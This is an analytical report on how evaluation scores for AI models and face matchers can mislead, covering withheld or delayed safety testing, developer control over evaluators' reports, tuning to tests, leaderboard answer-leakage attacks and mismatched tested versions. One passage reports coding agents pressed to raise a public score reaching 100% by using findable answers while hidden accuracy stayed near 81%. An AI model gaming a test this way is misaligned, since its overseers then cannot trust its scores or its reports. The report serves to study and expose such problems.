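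In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's Rekognition had matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, Amazon replied with a similar experiment of its own and objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting instead of the 99% Amazon recommended for police work. That November, members of Congress asked Amazon for the results of its internal tests and asked whether anyone had independently verified them, according to Biometric Update's *Members of U.S. Congress criticize Amazon responses in new letter*.

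In January 2019, while rebutting a critical research paper, Amazon gave its reasons for not entering the NIST test. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, explained that Rekognition combined several models with proprietary systems for processing, storing and searching data. He wrote that it could not be "downloaded" and that testing its components in isolation would not reproduce what customers used. He offered to work with NIST on a test of the live API. The post had originally described NIST's test as one for a "simple computer vision" model, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Amazon revised the post on 1 February "to accurately reflect the current state of testing with NIST".

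The post also reports an in-house test in which Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a set of a million images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. It does not say how many genuine pairs the matcher missed at that threshold.

NIST did not accept that cloud services were a special case. Its December 2019 study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, but none from Amazon. Patrick Grother, who led the research, said other companies with cloud systems had managed to submit software, as *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (Harwell, 2019) reported. They included Microsoft, whose software Grother called "very capable and very reliable". He also said the test was still open to Amazon. By January 2020, NIST and Amazon had been discussing a submission for some months. Privacy SOS, a critic of facial recognition, wrote that Amazon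 had "refused to participate".

Amazon's objection is partly valid. Software in NIST's test may not contact a server, so Amazon would have had to package part of Rekognition specially, and the score would have measured that package rather than the live service. But Microsoft supplied such a package, and a score for Amazon's matcher alone would still have let buyers compare it with others. Some products can't enter the test at all, such as Apple's face unlock, which is excluded because it relies on infrared images. Amazon's absence is weak evidence about Rekognition's accuracy, because a company with an accurate matcher might also have stayed out if its architecture made the software hard to submit.

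In June 2020, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a year. Biometric Update's *U.S. Congress member welcomes AWS's facial recognition moratorium, demands further explanations* reports that Jimmy Gomez, a member of Congress who had pressed the company since 2018, welcomed the decision and asked again about NIST testing. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason. Around 2022, a reply on Amazon's support forum, under the heading *Rekognition and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verification*, put a NIST submission on the "multi-year roadmap" but gave no date.

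By October 2024, Amazon had an outside test result, though not from NIST. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a public description of the service, cites a test by iBeta, a private laboratory with NIST accreditation. iBeta divided its photographs into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition recognised at least 99.97% of same-person pairs in every group and wrongly matched at most about one in 800,000 pairs of different people. These figures are excellent, but the photographs were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, and a buyer cannot compare the figures with NIST's, which come from different images. The same document lists the ban on police use as still in force.

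Buyers reacted differently to the missing NIST score. One customer asked on the forum, in *AWS Rekognition NIST*, whether Amazon planned to have the service tested, because many of the customer's contracts required it. The reply cited a government security authorisation, which does not measure how accurately the service matches faces. Ever AI, a smaller company, said its NIST ranking brought it a steady stream of customers. But Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*, which quotes Ever AI, reports that most of the top scorers did not supply the US government.

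### Frontier models released without published outside tests

There is no public list like NIST's showing which frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, have been entered in outside tests. Outsiders mostly rely on the system card or model card, the developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and tests. If there is no card, they cannot tell whether the developer skipped outside testing, kept the results private or is late in publishing the card.

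Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. The company told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations and assurance evaluations, and that a report was coming, but it still had not published one a week later. OpenAI had earlier published the card for its Deep Research model several weeks late. When it released GPT-4.1 that April, it said it would not publish a separate card because the model was "not a frontier model", as *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come with Trust Issues* reports. That is a reasonable ground for skipping expensive tests if the model has no new dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI made that judgement itself.

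xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. The company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be transparent about its risk assessments, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* says Pro was probably the best model in the world at the time for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research and cyberattacks. Its writers knew of no safety evaluations of Pro, and later added that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro. The missing cards are good evidence of a gap in what OpenAI publishes, but weaker evidence of a gap in testing, since OpenAI could have run tests without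 reporting them.

An evaluator can also end a test without giving a result. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, but gave no formal assessment before the launch on 5 February because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The British and US government institutes also tested the model.

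Despite these cases, developers still allow some outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits OpenAI with "strong external testing" and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with developers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But outside evaluators need the developer's permission, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, and the developer can grant or refuse it for each release. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

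### Who decides whether a safety report appears

An evaluator's contract may let the developer decide whether the public sees a result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its agreements with outside testers. Testers may publish non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

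Another excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality for results from the public version, and for most other information after two years. It expressly keeps the duty for results from versions OpenAI has not released. A tester who finds something alarming in an early checkpoint, or in a version with reduced safeguards, may therefore still need permission to disclose it after the product launches.

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check the facts. It offers to pay testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. It also names reports it approved, by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, but readers can't tell from this list whether OpenAI has ever refused one.

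Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions made after OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review by the developer was reasonable for a publication not meant as formal oversight. METR (2025) also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of how the company had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. For its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. It let the companies approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report.

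Developers sometimes publish an evaluator's findings in their own documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses results from Britain's AISI that Anthropic reported in its card. Readers get the findings quickly this way, but the developer writes the text around them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares options for publishing what evaluators find when they work inside a company. Publishing nothing carries the least risk for the company and may make it more willing to let evaluators in, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the company fixed the problems the evaluators found. The paper also describes a compromise in which the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states in the report whether any redactions affect its conclusions.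 METR had already included a statement of this kind in its report on GPT-5. However, a developer with the power to block the whole report could also keep readers from seeing that statement.

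## Tuning a model to the test

A developer that submits its only version and publishes the score can still mislead readers by tuning the model to the test. Such tuning raises the model's score on a particular test without a matching gain in the ability the test should measure.

Suppose a month of training raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 60 to 70. To find out how much of the gain came from tuning to the test, an evaluator could test the versions from before and after the training on new problems. If the score on the new problems also rises by 10 points, the model has improved. If it rises by only 2, the other 8 points came from tuning. The result depends on the choice of new problems, because a model that has adapted to the test's particular questions will lose its gain on new questions from the same source, but one that has adapted to the test's format will keep its gain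 on any new questions in that format.

Access to a test's answers can also inflate a model's score. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), users repeatedly pressed two coding agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to raise their scores on public questions whose answers the agents could find. The public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while accuracy on hidden questions stayed near 81%. Tuning a model to a test doesn't require the answers, however. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that example problems from a benchmark can teach a language model the statistical regularities of the task even if it memorises nothing.

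Tuning also differs from best-of-N selection, which leaves the variants unchanged. Developers often do both, because the best of ten variants may then become the starting point for ten more.

### Hard cases

What counts as tuning a model to the test depends on which ability the test should measure, and people can disagree about that. A developer might train a chatbot on thousands of questions that Arena's visitors have asked. This improves the product for customers who ask similar questions, but Arena's visitors don't represent everyone. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 Arena conversations in which dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A literature teacher may gain nothing from a model trained on those conversations.

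Tuning for style is harder to judge. Voters may like long, cheerful answers with headings and lists, and a developer can train a model to write that way without making its answers more accurate. Arena measures what people prefer, so its ranking is useful to a customer with the same taste but misleads a reader who treats it as a guide to accuracy. The chat-tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena raised this question.

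Passport photographs show one face from the front in even light. Suppose a company trains its face matcher mainly on such photographs, and the matcher then scores higher on a test that compares them. A border agency would benefit, though perhaps by less than the score suggests, because it compares passport photographs with live camera pictures. A police force searching blurred street footage might not benefit at all. Whether the training counts as tuning to the test therefore depends on how the buyer will use the matcher.

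### How repeated scores reveal hidden answers

Many evaluators keep the test's answers secret, but every score they report gives some information about those answers. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, publishes the test questions and lets teams submit predictions many times. It scores each submission on one part of the questions, the public split, and shows the result on a leaderboard. It withholds the scores on the rest, the private split, until the competition ends, then uses them to decide the winner.

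A team could find the public answers by changing one prediction at a time. If the score goes up, the new prediction is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. That takes one submission per question. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster method for yes-or-no questions that works even with random guesses:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
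3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose the hidden answers to five questions are yes, no, yes, yes, no. The team submits four random lists.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 5 |
| List B | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
| List C | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
| List D | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 5 |
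| Majority of A, B and C | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |

The team drops list D and combines the other three by majority vote. Each of the three scored 60%, but the combination scores 80%, even though the team has not looked at the questions. Each answer on a list that scores above 50% is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and these small advantages add up when many such lists vote.

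On a real test the advantage of each list is tiny, so the method needs many submissions. With n public questions and k random lists, the normal approximation gives the combined list an expected public score of about

Φ( √( k / (πn) ) )

where Φ is the normal probability from the earlier section on best-of-N selection. The table shows the results for 4,000 public questions.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list, public score | Combined list, public score | Combined list, new questions |
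|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 52.7% | 65.5% | 50% |

Combining lists keeps raising the score after picking the best list stops helping, which happens soon. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved rapidly with the number of submissions, but the combined list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000. For a test of this size, rounding the scores would help only if the steps were larger than about 1.6 points, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places.

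A developer can do much the same thing without meaning to. Suppose its engineers try forty small changes to a model that have no real effect. About twenty will raise the public score by chance. The engineers keep those twenty, discard the rest, and believe they have made progress.

Kaggle's private split protects the final ranking because nobody gets feedback from it during the competition. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends judging contestants only on examples that were never used to compute a reported score. But the public leaderboard can still be wrong, and a benchmark that stays open for years has no closing date on which to reveal a private ranking.

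### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the same developer's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is 1 point and the leaderboard shows 70. If the developer submits three versions that actually score 70.4, 69.8 and 70.9, it sees 70 each time, so the developer has no basis for choosing among them. If a fourth version scores 71.3, the leaderboard shows 71, because the Ladder also rounds new scores to a multiple of the margin.

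The leak is small because the score can change only a limited number of times. With a margin of 1 point on a scale of 100, it can rise at most about 100 times, even if the developer makes a million submissions. All the feedback the developer receives can therefore be summarized in a short list of when the score rose and to what value.

Blum and Hardt turn this into a guarantee by counting the models a developer could end up with. If a developer fixes a model before receiving any feedback, the chance that its score on n questions is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). A developer that responds to feedback could end up with any of several models, depending on the feedback. Multiplying that chance by the number of possible models gives an upper limit on the chance that any of their scores is wrong by more than ε. With exact scores, the number of possible models can grow so fast with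 each submission that the limit becomes useless, but under the Ladder it grows slowly enough for the limit to remain useful.

With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error of a leaderboard that reports exact scores grows in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than the cube root of (log k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the exact-score error by 10 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can keep its worst-case error below the order of √((log k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) comes closer to that limit by adding randomness to the Ladder.

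The margin hides real improvements that are smaller than it, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They reran a Kaggle photo-quality contest with this version, using 1,785 submissions from about 200 teams, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. The contest had shown little overfitting (adaptation to the public questions that does not carry over to new ones), so the rerun is evidence that the Ladder does little harm but not that the contest needed it.

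The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a competitor had 30 accounts, the test would need about 30 times as many questions.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

The ImageNet challenge tested how well software could recognise objects in photographs. Its organisers kept the answers on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In 2015, a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to get around this limit. On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded the limit this way.

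In a second statement, on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) named Baidu and said its team had made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the rule allowed about 48. More than 40 of them came within five days in March. The organisers said the team could have picked the best of many very similar systems (best-of-N selection), which they thought would give "a small but potentially significant advantage". It could also have used the test results to decide which methods to develop further (tuning).

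The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. They were also concerned about later systems that built on those results. Their statement included an apology from the team, which called the extra submissions a "mistake" and said it had added a note to its paper. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu later dismissed a team member and said a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

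The statements show that the team broke the rule, but not how much its score gained. The organisers had no second hidden test on which to measure the gain. A limit on submissions slows the leak of information about the test only if the evaluator can tell who is submitting. NIST makes face recognition developers wait four months between submissions, and it can enforce this limit more easily because it deals with named organisations.

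### Training on Arena's data

Developers can learn what kinds of questions to expect on Arena, although they cannot reconstruct a fixed list of answers because visitors keep asking new questions. A developer whose model takes part through an endpoint receives the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

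Old prompts are useful because some are repeated. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. To that extent, training on last month's prompts resembles training on leaked questions, except that there is no official answer to memorise.

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. The rest of the mix covered instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They then tested each version on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. For ArenaHard, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better.

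| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising by 26 points, which is far too large a gain to be luck with 500 prompts. MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues consider the gain a conservative estimate, because they trained only three versions and did not try to find the best settings.

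Arena objected that the experiment was run on ArenaHard, not on Arena itself. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation comes from comparing models in general, and it may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data. On Arena's scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would mean a gain of about 205 points, but the experiment gives no good reason to expect a gain that large from human votes.

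It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from tuning to the test. MMLU tests factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning new facts. The flat MMLU scores therefore show only that the gain did not extend to that kind of test. A better comparison would use difficult open-ended questions from people who have never visited Arena. If the Arena-trained versions also won more often on those, the training would have made the model more useful in general. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena's kind of question, and some developers have far more of this data than others.

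### Evidence from old benchmarks

Repeated testing can in theory inflate scores severely, but researchers who looked for this found much less than they expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that developers had been using for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and tested models from the whole period. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

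Adaptation to the old images, harder new images, and chance could each cause part of such a drop. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If adaptation were the cause, newer models should lose more, because their developers had more years of published results to learn from, but they lost less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy is roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 60% on the old images gets about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% gets about 69%. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest ones.

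*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. The two usually agreed closely, and even among the top submissions, where adaptation should be greatest, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. In many contests the gap was larger than chance would explain, so some adaptation probably occurred. The clear exceptions had unusual tests. One contest had only 90 examples in its public split, another drew all its data from seven people, and a third did not divide its data at random.

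One explanation for this, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers may act only on clear improvements over their previous best, which is in effect what the Ladder does. Another, which also appears in Yang and Chen's calculations, is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so developers have fewer chance differences to exploit.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They chose one combination by its score on separate validation data, which is the accepted method, and one by its score on the test itself. Choosing on the test raised the test score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small language test in which a model decides whether two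 sentences mean the same thing. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs it made no difference, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. The models' ranking also hardly changed.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test does little harm to a ranking if every developer does it, but their figures show that it can change the ranking if only one does. On MRPC, the models DeBERTa and RoBERTa scored 86.2% and 86.0% when the researchers chose both models' settings without using the test. When they chose RoBERTa's settings on the test, it scored 87.1%, which would have moved it past DeBERTa into first place. The researchers picked the 30 combinations of settings at random, so they didn't use earlier results to choose later ones. A developer who studies each result before the next attempt could gain more.

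### Evidence from language models

These reassuring results come mostly from tests with one overall score, but language model benchmarks often report a score for each of several tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting several scores can weaken the Ladder's protection. New records soon become rare when there is only one score, but with ten tasks, a model that is worse overall may still set a record on one task or on some weighted average, and each such record gives the developer more information. In the worst case, the number of questions needed for reliable scores grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions.

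They also simulated an attack on archived results from four language model benchmarks. Each fake entry was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two real models according to a random rule. As with the random lists, the attacker kept the routers that did well and combined them by majority vote. One simulated leaderboard reported an overall score only when it set a new record. The other reported a router's task scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The attacker made 32,768 submissions, but only 2,048 on LiveBench.

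| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

A false winner is a final router that came first on the questions the attacker had used but not on held-out questions. No router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Requiring a margin of half a point before reporting a score cut false winners on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% for the overall score, but only to 66.8% for task scores. No honest developer would make thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But their result means that experience with ImageNet gives little assurance about a benchmark with many scores.

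Comparisons of public and hidden questions give mixed evidence about real models. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points, and only one did worse, by 0.8. The public tasks may be easier, but that alone would not explain why the gap was about 8 points for OpenAI's models and 5 for Google's and Anthropic's. Because so few models were tested, the paper treats the differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorisation.

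Automated development could make the problem worse, because a program can test thousands of changes against the same score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the version with the best public score. On one contest problem, two such systems both improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. Across the study's ten problems, the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that one entry in a 2025 contest for language model agents had a public score of 45.45 and a private score of 63.64, enough to overtake several entries that had been 18 points ahead of it.

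A gap between public and private scores is not always a sign of tuning. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026), for example, reports an entrant's scores in a 2026 Kaggle contest for several submissions that adapted a language model to solve puzzles. The submission with the best private score, 0.860, scored only 0.844 on the public leaderboard. Another model, which Patel used for comparison, had the best public score, 0.856, but a private score of only 0.832, so choosing by public score would have meant passing over the model that did best in private.

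The second model's drop, which Patel blames on overfitting to the public split, could equally be due to chance. All the scores in the record are multiples of 0.004, which suggests about 250 questions in each split. If so, the entry with the best private score answered 211 public questions correctly and 215 private ones. The standard error of a score near 0.85 on 250 questions is about 0.023, so all of these gaps are within the range expected from chance. A clearer sign of tuning in Patel's account is that competitors discussed a default guess for one type of puzzle that raised the public score and lowered the private one.

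*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), written by an entrant in a medical imaging contest, reaches a similar conclusion about small score differences. Decisions that changed the public score a lot also helped on the private split, but those that changed it only slightly did not. By the paper's estimate, a public gain of 0.003 points pointed in the right direction only 60 to 70% of the time. A developer who keeps every such change will end up with a public score that overstates the model's performance, even if each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

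## When the tested version is not the one in use

Even a score that owes nothing to luck or tuning can mislead customers if they use a different version from the one tested. A version mismatch is a difference between the submitted version and the version in use that could change the result. Many differences don't matter. For example, redesigning the chat window doesn't change a mathematics score, but reducing the thinking budget may lower it a great deal.

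The tested version can differ from the one in use in four ways. A developer may submit a special build that it does not release, or it may release the submitted model with different settings. A customer may run an older or newer release than the one tested, or may rely on a test of a different product, perhaps because it has no test of the one it bought. Only the developer knows how a special build differs from the product, so the developer has to disclose the differences. A customer relying on another product's test can usually catch the mistake by checking the name on the report.

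An evaluator can measure the effect of a mismatch by testing both versions in the same way. Evaluators did this with Meta's Llama 4 and came close to doing so with OpenAI's o3. The evidence about face-matching systems at the US border and in the English county of Essex is less direct.

### A special build: Llama 4 Maverick

The "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena with a score of 1417, which Meta quoted when it announced the model. Arena then added the version the public could download, which ranked 32nd by 12 April 2025, as The Decoder reported.

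Arena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, including the visitors' prompts, the models' answers and the votes. That version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena described the version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It said Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena promised to tighten those rules.

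Length and formatting explain only part of the fall. Arena's optional style control adjustment estimates how much they sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. With it on, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, still far above the public version's 32nd. The rest of the gap could come from tone, which the adjustment may not capture, or from real differences in late training. Faulty installations may also have lowered the public version's score. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed them for the uneven quality that users reported and expected the services hosting the model to need several days to fix them. Arena tested the public version within about a week of its release, when some of these faults may have remained.

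A fall of thirty places may also reflect only a modest loss of points. The Decoder notes that the scores of neighbouring models often differ very little.

Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, calling the allegation "simply not true". His denial does not address the separate charge that Meta submitted a version customers could not get. A company can do that even if it keeps every test question out of its training data.

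In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, adds that LeCun had recently said he had barely been involved in the company's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving to found his own company after disagreements over Meta's direction. His remark is consistent with what Meta had disclosed about Arena, but it is weak evidence about the other numbers in Meta's table.

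If a developer uses different models for different benchmarks, its results table doesn't describe any single model. For example, a developer with three variants that have different strengths might report the best score on each test, while a rival has only one model to report.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Variant B | 70 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
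| Variant C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Published scores | 80 | 80 | 90 | 83 |
| Rival's model | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The rival's model has a higher average than any of the three variants, yet the published scores are higher than the rival's on every test. Each published score is accurate, and a second round of testing would confirm it. The mistake is to read the row as the scores of a single model. A customer who wants the variant that scores 90 in chat has to accept its 60 in mathematics. The row would describe a real product only if the developer sold a system that sent each question to the most suitable variant.

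Meta made the error in this case. It chose the build that was tested, then featured the score prominently in the launch of a product that did not include that build. A careful reader could tell from the words "experimental chat version" that the tested version was different, but not how, and outsiders could not download it to find out.

### Other settings and another model: OpenAI's o3

ARC Prize is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024 it tested a preview of o3, a new OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results on 100 unpublished puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model at two settings. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

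The model and the puzzles were the same in both runs, so the setting alone accounts for the difference in scores. The larger run scored 12 points higher but used about 172 times as much computing. It produced 5.7 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 33.5 million in the smaller run. At a price ARC Prize applied later, the smaller run would have cost about $26 per puzzle and the larger about $4,560. Only the smaller run met the leaderboard's spending limit of $10,000. A customer with the same model who could afford only six samples should have expected a score of about 76% rather than 88%.

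OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again on ARC-AGI-1, the same version of the test.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| December preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| April release | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| April release | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| April release | High reasoning effort | No reliable score |

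Chance cannot explain the difference. The medium setting scored 23 points less than the cheaper December run, and with 100 puzzles the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points at most. Missing answers cannot explain it either. At medium effort the model returned 93 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still below that of the December run.

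At high effort, the model returned only 37 answers, too few to give a useful score. Of those, 82% were correct. Its score on the full set would have been about 30% if it had failed all the other puzzles, and about 93% if it had solved them all. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that answers that came back sooner were more often right, so the 82% probably overstates the model's ability. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

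The names of the settings can mislead readers. ARC Prize calls the six-sample run of the preview "low compute", and OpenAI's product has a "low" reasoning effort. But ARC Prize wrote that every compute tier of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested in December, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Someone who matched the labels would compare the preview's 76% with the released model's 41% and wrongly conclude that the model had got much worse under the same conditions.

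The released o3 was also a different model from the preview, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize. It could read images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The preview's training had included 75% of the puzzles that ARC-AGI publishes for training, while OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. The amount of computing also changed between the two tests, so an outsider cannot tell how much each change lowered the score.

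The training data matter most in interpreting the December score. The 100 puzzles behind the score came from a separate set, so the preview had not memorised their answers. But training on similar puzzles may have tuned it to this kind of task. In December, ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much the training contributed to the score.

Versions are hard to compare when the test changes as well. This happened with a second test, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 on 20 December 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, close to 10%, on 18 April 2025. Epoch AI pointed out that its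 test used 290 problems, while OpenAI's score might have come from an earlier set of 180.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had disclosed that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive" use of computing during the test. Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, which agreed with the 10% that Epoch AI later measured. Most people remembered the 25%, although anyone who read the full results could have predicted Epoch AI's finding.

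Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* also discloses that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. This would have made tuning possible, though access alone is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. An evaluator could look for tuning by comparing a model's score on the 50 hidden problems with its score on the others, but with so few hidden problems, only a large gap would be convincing.

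OpenAI had a sensible commercial reason for the change, since few customers would pay thousands of dollars for the answer to one puzzle. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said in a livestream that the production version was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the one OpenAI had shown in December.

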